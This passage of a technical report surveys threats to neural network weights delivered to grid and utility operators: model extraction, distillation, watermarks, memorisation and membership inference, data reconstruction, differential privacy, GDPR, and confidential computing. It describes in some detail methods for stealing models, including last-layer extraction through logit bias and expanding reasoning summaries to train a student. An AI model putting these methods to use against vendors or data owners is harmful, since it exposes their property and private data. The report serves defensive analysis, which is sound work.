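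Other researchers have since removed several of these assumptions. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) needed only the final label, such as "shirt" or "shoe". They copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, which no one had previously done from labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but the inputs were random numbers rather than pictures, so the figure does not directly show how often the copies would agree in ordinary use. Grouping observations by neuron had been a bottleneck in such attacks, and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude.

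An attacker need not know the architecture in advance either. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows this for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each neuron in a convolutional layer sees only a small patch of its input, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The patch size gives the filter size, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives the step by which the filter moves. The method recovered the architecture of every network tested. Extracting one of them in full took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes.

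All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, which takes text instead of continuous numbers and contains components that the attacks cannot handle. Nobody has come close to copying a large language model exactly. But many industrial models are also tiny, and a vendor of a small ReLU network that returns precise numbers should assume that a determined customer could copy it exactly.

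### What a language model's answers reveal about its size

The way language models produce text makes partial extraction possible. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its last layer calculates the scores by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a table W, where h is the model's hidden width. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, whereas h is typically a few thousand.

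Imagine a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, in which the internal numbers a and b produce the scores

(a, b, a + b)

If each answer contains three scores and the last is always the sum of the other two, anyone can notice the pattern after seeing a few answers. Only two of the scores are independent, so every answer lies on the same plane. Likewise, 100,000 scores calculated from 4,096 internal numbers lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. Someone who collects more than 4,096 sets of scores will find that each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets is the rank of the collection, and it equals the hidden width.

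Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this argument to build an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They first tested it on open models whose width they could check. For GPT-2 Small, it gave a width of 757 instead of the official 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

Commercial services did not return all the scores. They did return probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. By raising different tokens in turn, the team could reconstruct the full list. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the results:

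| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |

The recovered layer is not an exact copy, because many pairs of last layer and internal numbers produce identical scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the normalisation step before the last layer can reduce that ambiguity to little more than a rotation. The attack still recovers only one layer out of dozens, and its inventors saw no obvious way to recover more. OpenAI and Google restricted the features it needed.

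Some of a model's architecture can still be inferred despite those restrictions. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only response times and the probability of the token the model produced. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exact in four cases. For models with at least three billion parameters, the average error in depth and total size was about 53%, so the method gives only a rough picture of the architecture. It also consumes more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million.

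An operator with a sealed model on its own machines can estimate the model's size more easily. Dividing the encrypted file's length by the number of bytes per weight gives a rough count of the weights, because encryption normally changes a file's length very little.

### Training an imitation

A competitor may only need a model that does the same job, even if its weights are different. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar answers. Oak Ridge's inverter networks were trained in a similar way, with a piece of hardware as the teacher. The student can have a different architecture. It learns the teacher's behaviour, including any engineering knowledge that appears in it, but the developer learns nothing directly about how the vendor trained the original.

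Distillation is also a legitimate technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes are about companies distilling other companies' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns can be hard to spot.

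On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the companies used resellers and proxy services to hide where requests came from. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which the model's vendor can hardly prevent. Martindale also reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling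 models*.

DeepSeek rebutted similar allegations about its R1 model in 2025. The accusers have commercial or national interests at stake, and the number of exchanges does not show how much a student model gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

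Controlled experiments give better evidence that the technique works. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on mathematics problems by distillation, by reinforcement learning (which rewards correct answers), or by both. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. They also tested a protection used by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. They had a weak model expand the summaries into plausible reasoning and trained a student model on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student gained about as much as one trained on the original reasoning. The students had at most three billion parameters, so how much a leading laboratory would benefit remains uncertain.

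Imitating a specialised infrastructure model can be even easier. The operator can record the model's inputs and outputs during a year of normal operation and train its own model on them, without sending any unusual queries. These records are most useful when the operator has no measurements of what the model estimates. A utility that uses a load forecasting model already has meter readings of the actual load, so the forecasts add little except what the vendor learned from other utilities. But most operators have no sensor at a transformer's hottest point, so the vendor's estimates of its temperature may be the only training labels available.

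### Limiting queries and blurring answers

Rate limits are a weak defence for a chatbot, whose honest customers may send millions of requests, but they suit narrow industrial models better. If the control room needs a transformer temperature every ten minutes, the model answers about 52,600 queries a year, and the 370,000 queries of the 2020 attack would take about seven years. The vendor can also have the sealed software reject readings that no transformer could produce, since the published attacks assume that the attacker can choose inputs freely. Both limits interfere with acceptance testing, when the operator wants to submit many extreme cases, so a vendor might lift them for a fixed period.

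A query limit enforced on the operator's premises needs more protection than one enforced in the vendor's cloud. In sealed designs like NVIDIA's, the vendor sees none of the queries, so the sealed software must count them. If ordinary software stores the count, an operator can lower it by restoring an earlier snapshot of the machine. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a proposal submitted to the internet's main standards body, would keep the count in protected hardware for this reason. Das also concedes that a customer entitled to ordinary answers can still train on them. A limit that blocks exact extraction may still allow plenty of answers for training an imitation. The all-neural grid simulation described earlier needed only 2,000 training samples.

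Monitoring for suspicious queries has the same weakness, even where the vendor can see the queries. *DistillGuard* (2026) states that a service cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one.

Coarser answers remove some of the information that extraction uses. For example, rounding a temperature to the nearest degree hides the tiny differences that reveal a kink. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, describe an attack that gets around rounding by comparing points further apart. From this and the label-only attacks, they conclude that reducing precision does not generally prevent extraction. It does make extraction harder, and may be worthwhile where the operator doesn't need the extra digits.

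Wu and colleagues broke TraintoDefend, a 2025 method that trains neurons to have similar weights so that an attacker will confuse them. It had been the only dedicated defence that researchers still believed effective against exact extraction. Existing attacks had run against it for 48 hours without success. The team found that these attacks still collected usable measurements but grouped them wrongly. A better grouping rule raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks they tested.

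Defences against distillation have fared little better. Antidistillation sampling alters a teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested settings that made the teacher 10%, 30% and 86% worse. At the two lower settings, students did poorly at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. Only the highest setting had a lasting effect, and it left the teacher nearly useless. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that the same defence can be judged differently depending on how many queries an attacker can make, what data the attacker already has and how the service can be used. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the teacher's reasoning instead, but this defence will also have to withstand reinforcement learning. The approach is unattractive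 for a grid operator anyway, because its control room would be relying on answers that the vendor has deliberately made worse.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Other techniques aim to identify a copy after someone has made it. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) distinguishes a watermark, which identifies a model's owner, from a fingerprint, which identifies the customer who received a particular copy. A vendor supplying ten utilities would want fingerprints, so that it could trace a leaked file to one of them.

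Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, which the vendor can check only by obtaining the suspect model's file. Others are secret inputs to which the model gives an unexpected answer chosen in advance, and the vendor can check these just by querying the suspect model. If a model sorts equipment faults into ten types and the vendor chooses random answers for 20 secret inputs, an unrelated model would match all 20 by luck about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Some watermarks of this second kind are designed to carry over to copies made through extraction.

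However, such a mark is technically a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An operator of critical infrastructure has good reason to forbid backdoors, even harmless ones. A vendor that wants to use such a mark should disclose that it exists and show that no plausible sensor reading can trigger it.

The evidence on durability is mixed. Lederer and colleagues reviewed 36 protection schemes and found that researchers had shown several to be vulnerable. A thief can try to remove a mark by fine-tuning the model or deleting small weights, write a new mark over the old one, or leave the mark in place and stop the check from working. Reordering neurons can also change the weights without changing any answer. In the transformer model, an engineer can put the 64 neurons of a hidden layer in any of about 10⁸⁹ orders and rearrange the neighbouring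 tables to match. A mark that depends on the position of particular weights will not survive this unless the vendor can undo the reordering. Most schemes were designed for image classifiers, and large networks have more room to hide a mark. There is little evidence that a mark in a network of 5,569 parameters would last.

A vendor may be able to recognize its model without planting a mark. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a language model's training examples, which leaves a faint statistical trace in the finished model. The vendor keeps a record of that order and tests whether a suspect model's probabilities correlate with it. If the suspect model returns only text, the vendor estimates the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. In an experiment on the open model OLMo-7B, the test gave results that chance would produce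 less than once in 5,000 trials. The experiment used up to 48 million answers, with as many as 16 for each of three million text fragments.

None of these methods stops anyone from using a stolen model, a point Refael and colleagues make about watermarks. To use them, the vendor must first suspect that a model is a copy and then get some access to it. Anyone can query a public chatbot, but to reach a copied transformer model on another utility's isolated control network, the vendor would need a right to inspect it or an informant.

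## What the weights can reveal about training data

Weights can reveal information about their training data, much of which may belong to someone other than the vendor. The load forecaster's vendor may have used meter readings that several utilities collected from their customers. A language model for control-room staff was probably trained on copyrighted manuals and licensed standards, and on web pages and maintenance reports that contain people's names and phone numbers.

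The training data may include operators' records. Suppose a water company gives its vendor three years of incident logs, load profiles and network layouts, and the vendor trains its model on them and sells the improved version to 20 other utilities. Each of those utilities then has weights trained partly on the water company's records. The contract may forbid this reuse, but the water company cannot inspect the other utilities' copies to check.

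Someone with access to the model might try to make it repeat a stored passage, test whether a particular record was in the training set, or reconstruct training data from the weights. A model that resists one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to another.

### Making a model repeat a stored passage

A model memorises a training example when its weights store that specific example in a way that lets someone recover it later. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), researchers measure more memorisation in larger models, with longer prompts, and for passages that are duplicated or very unusual. The standard test gives the model the first part of a known training passage and checks whether it returns the rest word for word.

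Testers have usually run this test once per passage, with the model picking its most probable token at every step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this can miss a stored passage. In one example, a single token of a 50-token continuation was only the model's second choice, so the output diverged from the passage and the test failed. With ordinary random sampling, the same model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

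They therefore measure the risk over repeated attempts. If one sample reproduces a passage with probability q, then n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each sample has probability q = 0.001 of reproducing a given training sequence, the chance that at least one of n = 1,000 samples does so is about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. Repeated sampling threatens secrets such as passwords because an attacker can try each candidate on the system the password protects and discard the wrong ones.

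A tester with readable weights can calculate q directly. The tester feeds in the whole passage once, reads off the probability that the model gives each token that actually comes next, and multiplies them:

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, the probability that it generates the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Someone who sees only the model's text would need about 200 samples to expect one copy of that passage, and millions to establish that another passage has a probability of one in a million. With a sealed model, multiplying the token probabilities directly is possible only if the vendor lets the model return them.

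But the tester must already have the passage. The water company could test for its own logs, but it lacks the other utilities' weights. Those utilities don't have the logs, so they would have to guess how a log entry begins and then decide whether the model's continuation is genuine or invented.

### How much of a book a model can hold

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated q throughout 200 books for 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time, using the first 50 tokens as the prompt and counting the next 50 as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations in those books reached the threshold.

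Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with a q of at least 50% covered 43%. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and a program that supplied the chapter headings, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection, stayed below 0.4% in every model.

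A data owner can therefore learn very little about the risk to their own documents from a vendor's average extraction rate. Cooper and colleagues had suspected that popular books would be easier to extract because copies and quotations of them are widespread online. An incident log that appears only once in the vendor's training data is probably hard to extract, like an obscure novel. The risk rises if e-mails, backups or monthly reports in that data also contain the log, or if the attacker already has part of the document. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised the extractable share from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

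Cooper and colleagues argue that weights holding most of a book could count as a copy or derivative work under US copyright law, although courts had not been receptive. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order infringing models destroyed. Cooper and colleagues consider a developer's defence weaker when it distributes a model than when it only runs the model internally. A vendor that delivers weights to operators is distributing the model. An operator could therefore lose a working system in a dispute over training text it had never seen.

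### Testing whether a record was in the training set

A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on than on new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) uses this difference to infer whether a given record was in the training set, with black-box access to the model. In stronger versions of the attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's errors on that record are more like the target model's.

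Training reference models for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so for years researchers could not tell whether membership inference attacks did poorly because they used too little compute or because of the models themselves. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They report each attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record that was not in the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

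Even the strong attack did poorly on models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data. Its best score was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters, and it scored only 0.553 against the largest, which had about a billion. The attack did better when training data was repeated. It scored 0.620 against a model trained once on its data and 0.744 against one trained twice on half as much. Some earlier studies reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared older training text with newer text, so the attack may only have distinguished old text from new.

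Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect that an example was in the training data and how easily a model would repeat it. A vendor that reports only a failed membership test has therefore not ruled out that the model will repeat passages from its training data. These results may not apply to today's leading models, which are far larger.

### Tests on electricity data

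Infrastructure models are often trained on few customers and on similar data many times over, which makes them easier targets for attacks that reveal training data. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of neural network that forecast the next 20 hours of electricity use from the previous 100. Each network was trained on data from 20 customers in a Portuguese dataset, and another 20 customers were left out of training for comparison.

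| Target network | Customers detected when reference models could include their data | Customers detected when reference models used other customers only |
|---|---|---|
| N-HiTS, a recent forecasting design | Up to 73% | Up to 13% |
| LSTM, an older and widely used design | Up to 38% | Up to 9% |

These are the best average results from five runs, at a setting that allowed no false alarms. With only 20 outsiders in each run, "no false alarms" is weak evidence of a low error rate. The 73% figure also varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The attacks weakened as the researchers added customers, so a model trained on thousands would probably leak less about each one.

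The paper calls the customers households, but it excluded any whose four quarter-hour readings added up to less than 200 kilowatts on average. Those that remained had an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home uses, so most were probably businesses or large buildings. This makes the result more relevant to a grid operator, since industrial load profiles can be commercially sensitive.

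The attacker needs the customer's readings in advance and learns only that the model trained on them. This does little harm unless membership is itself sensitive, for example because the dataset covers only military sites. The attack may be more useful to an operator that suspects a vendor of training on its readings without permission, because the operator already has the records to test.

Models can also reveal facts that never appeared in the training data. In *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy*, Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues (2023) trained a separate forecaster on half-hourly readings from each of 4,233 Irish households. Their attack fed a forecaster random readings, then repeatedly fed its forecasts back in until they formed a characteristic pattern. A second network learned to link these patterns to household traits. It distinguished people living alone with an AUC of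 0.81, compared with 0.86 for a network that saw the actual readings. Across eight traits, the averages were 0.71 and 0.77.

The forecasting models were smaller than an average household's data, so a small file does not guarantee privacy. But each model was trained on a single home, and this experiment gives no reason to think that an attacker could pick out one home from a district model trained on thousands. A model that a vendor has adapted to one plant is the closer industrial parallel.

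*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) extends these attacks to models that fill gaps in a series of readings. It describes a membership attack that needs only black-box access and a related attack that infers whether a peak occurred in a hidden part of the series.

Sealing the weights does not stop any of these attacks, because they use the model's answers. Hiding the answers may also not be enough. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of up to 0.907 from measurements of a small device's power consumption alone. A utility might run such a device in an unattended substation, though the result may not apply to a rack of servers.

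The evidence on infrastructure is still limited. These experiments used consumption data or small research models, and none tested whether a network diagram, a protection setting or an incident log could be recovered from a commercial product.

### Rebuilding the data from the weights

In 2022, Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small networks that sorted pictures into two classes. Training such a network tends to leave its weights close to a weighted sum of the gradients of certain training examples. The attack searches for images whose gradients would add up to the network's weights, adjusting the pixels a little at a time. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two words.

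In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched for a dataset that could substitute for the hidden training data. They assumed the attacker has a public model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and looked for public texts whose combined gradients point from the first set of weights towards the second. In one test, the hidden data were 10,000 news articles used to fine-tune a model to sort news into four categories. They used this method to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, then labelled them with the fine-tuned model. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data.

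This is useful to someone who wants to imitate the model, but it did not recover the articles. The chosen passages shared only slightly more vocabulary with the real data than random passages did. The method also needs a lot of public text related to the secret data, which an attacker is unlikely to find for relay settings or valve positions.

Reconstruction is much easier if the attacker sees individual training updates. Take a hidden neuron in the load forecaster's first layer, with weight wⱼ on input j and bias b. For a single training example,

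∂L/∂wⱼ = δ · xⱼ and ∂L/∂b = δ

where δ is the rate at which the error changes with that neuron's total. Dividing the first by the second gives xⱼ, the input itself. If the two gradients are 0.3 and 0.2, the reading was 1.5 standard deviations above average. Finished weights combine many thousands of updates, so this division no longer works on them.

Training data can also leak through federated learning, in which a vendor's customers train on site and send back only model updates. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed electricity readings from such updates, even though each update covered a batch of examples. On several types of network, its reconstruction errors were two to ten times smaller than those of earlier attacks. Readings were harder to reconstruct from networks that process them one after another and discard some information along the way. Keeping raw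 readings on site therefore protects them only if the updates are protected too.

### Cleaning the data and separating customers

Removing duplicates is the easiest defence, and both the book experiments and the tests with repeated training suggest that it helps, but it is harder for time series. Johansson and colleagues cut each customer's readings into overlapping windows, each starting one hour after the last, so a typical reading appeared in 120 training records. No two records were identical, so a search for exact duplicates would have found none. A vendor can use fewer overlapping windows, but this leaves fewer training examples.

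Vendors can also delete names, addresses, coordinates and equipment numbers before training. This removes the most damaging details from anything the model might repeat, but a load curve without a name still records a particular customer's electricity use. *Unique in the Smart Grid* (2022) states that the law prohibits publishing its consumption data because the data is too sensitive. Incident logs have a similar problem, since an entry about "the only pumping station on the island" identifies the site without naming it.

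A stronger option is to keep each customer's data out of the shared model altogether. The vendor freezes the shared weights, W, and trains a small add-on for each operator:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are two narrow tables. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The vendor delivers the add-on only to the operator whose data produced it, so other customers' files contain nothing from that operator. This also means the vendor can't use the operator's data to improve its main product, which some vendors will resist or charge for.

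The add-on needs as much protection as the logs used to train it. Like the Irish forecasters, its training data comes from one organisation, and it is the difference between two sets of weights, which is what Morris and colleagues exploited. It also does not protect the people whose data went into the shared model.

### Differential privacy

Only differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn about a record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

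P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training must therefore be almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not the record is in the training data. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and this δ (unrelated to the one above) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Leaving δ aside, ε limits how much an attacker's odds can change. With ε = 2, the odds can grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 88% sure, and one who starts at 1% can reach about 7%. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the attacker who started at 50% could in theory become 99.97% sure. A vendor that advertises differential privacy with a large ε has therefore promised very little, although real attacks usually fall well short of these limits.

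To limit what the weights reveal about any one training example, the vendor changes the training step. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, adds random noise to the sum of all the gradients, and then updates the weights. No single example can then move the weights far, and the noise hides what influence remains.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained this way from the start with ε of at most 2. The researchers tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had shown some. The cost in accuracy was high:

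| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, trained without differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% |

Google says the resulting model performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation, but *VaultGemma* warns that this leaves all the data from the first stage of training exposed, particularly when outsiders can read the weights.

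An operator should also ask what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a document that is repeated or split across sequences counts as several records. For a group of k records, ε grows to kε. With an ε of 2 per sequence, a log that fills ten sequences has an ε of 20, which provides almost no formal guarantee. A utility would want the guarantee to cover all its data as a single unit, but that requires more noise and works only if the vendor has many customers.

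Later work found that differential privacy can also make a model's writing less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the text it then wrote. For recent articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% without having seen the articles, so fine-tuning at the strictest setting gave no measurable benefit. The private models made up false facts where they had failed to learn the true ones.

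A fact also had to appear several times in the training data before a model trained with differential privacy learned it. This is a serious drawback for infrastructure, where the most valuable example may be a fault that has happened only once. Differential privacy therefore suits a load forecaster trained on millions of similar readings much better than a model that has to recognise rare failures.

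### When weights count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, which includes a household's load profile but normally not a substation diagram. It is harder to determine whether weights trained on household data are themselves personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected a general answer either way in its Opinion 28/2024.

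Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the vendor or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should look at how the vendor chose and cleaned its data and how well the model resists known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. Because the test applies to every person, an average extraction rate is weak evidence of anonymity, both legally and statistically.

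The form of delivery also matters because, under the opinion, a model open to the public may need to withstand more than one that only a company's employees can reach. A recipient who can read the weights can attempt every attack described above. The French authority, the CNIL, said in July 2025 guidance that a system built around a non-anonymous model may still fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make extraction sufficiently unlikely. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can be personal data for a company able to identify the people concerned but not for every recipient. By the same reasoning, sealed weights might be personal data for the vendor but not for the operator. No regulator has confirmed this for a sealed model in a control room, and it would depend on how well the seal and query limits work.

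If the weights are personal data, an operator that stores and runs them needs a legal basis and may have to deal with requests for access or erasure. The Board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer did not, an authority can order the developer to erase the data or, in serious cases, the model. An operator can reduce this risk before signing by asking for the vendor's anonymity assessment, including the attacks the vendor tried, the results for the worst-affected people and the form of delivery the vendor assumed. An assessment that assumed access through a cloud service is little evidence that a file of readable weights is anonymous.

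## Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved hardware

Sealed delivery is meant to stop anyone from reading and copying the weights, though it cannot stop an operator from studying the model through its answers. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and standard software does both well. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder, because the processor needs them unencrypted and the operator houses and administers the machine.

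### Protected memory in processors and GPUs

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read everything in memory. Many servers also run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Whoever controls the hypervisor can usually read the memory of all of them.

A trusted execution environment prevents the administrator from inspecting the programs running inside it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the hardware makes the environment's memory unreadable even to the operating system's kernel, and switches off breakpoints, performance counters and other debugging tools. The hardware also produces signed evidence of the code that is running, which is called attestation.

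MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early versions, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine, so ordinary programs run inside it with few changes. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

That is enough for the transformer model with 5,569 parameters, which any processor can run. A large language model needs graphics processing units (GPUs), separate chips with their own memory. GPUs gained this protection only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely used GPU to have it. The confidential virtual machine sends the weights to the GPU through an encrypted channel, and the GPU decrypts them in private memory with its own debugging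 functions turned off.

If an accelerator lacks these features, engineers can let only the protected part of the main processor communicate with it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel between the chips unencrypted.

A 140-gigabyte model must be split across GPUs because one H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the links between the GPUs need protection as well. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its Blackwell generation encrypts these links for groups of up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for a whole rack in the newer Vera Rubin system.

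### From the vendor's build to the released key

In NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, the vendor first builds an image, a file containing everything in the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the inference server, the program that requests attestation, the GPU libraries and a few supporting parts. Nobody can log in to the virtual machine. The vendor signs the image so that the operator can detect a substitute, and encrypts the weights.

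AES-GCM, a very common cipher, can safely encrypt only about 69 gigabytes as a single message, so the vendor has to split a 140-gigabyte file into at least three parts.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the vendor then loads the decryption key and a policy stating when the key may be released into a key-management service on the customer's premises. The company that runs the machines sets up the firmware, switches the GPUs to confidential mode and starts the image.

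During startup, the hardware measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. A common method chains the fingerprints together:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

where cᵢ is the i-th component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If someone alters the second component, m₂ changes and so does every later value. Nobody knows a practical way to choose a later component that brings the final value back to the approved one.

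A program called the verifier then sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware returns evidence from the processor and the GPU that is tied to that nonce and signed with keys the manufacturers built into the chips. Without the nonce, an operator could start the machine with approved software in March and record the evidence, install altered software in April, and send the March recording.

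The verifier compares the evidence with approved reference values. The signature shows that the evidence came from a real chip rather than a program imitating one. Comparing the software measurements catches an inference server modified to write the decrypted weights to disk. Other checks reject firmware with a known flaw, a GPU in ordinary mode, active debugging functions, and certificates that the manufacturer has revoked.

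If everything matches, the key service checks who is asking and sends the key. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the evidence also includes a temporary public key that the protected environment has just created. The service encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper who forwards genuine evidence to the service therefore gets back a message they cannot read.

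The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests. Under NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, any mismatch must prevent the key's release. The system must log each attestation and key release without recording prompts, answers or weights.

### Who is trusted with what

This table condenses the division of responsibility in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

| Party | Controls | Others rely on it for | Must not have |
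|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Weights, image, key-release policy | Defining the approved software | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operating logs |
| Owner of the data | Users, inputs, outputs, retention of logs | Deciding what data may enter | Decrypted weights, model keys |
| Company running the machines | Servers, firmware, network, power | Availability and a correct launch | Decrypted weights, model keys, contents of protected memory |
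| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation and measurement tools | Correct code and patches | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | User interface, permissions, handling of prompts | Following the data owner's policy | Decrypted weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier, key service | Enforcing the policy and keeping an audit record | By default, administration of the servers |
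| End user | Prompts and files | Submitting only authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

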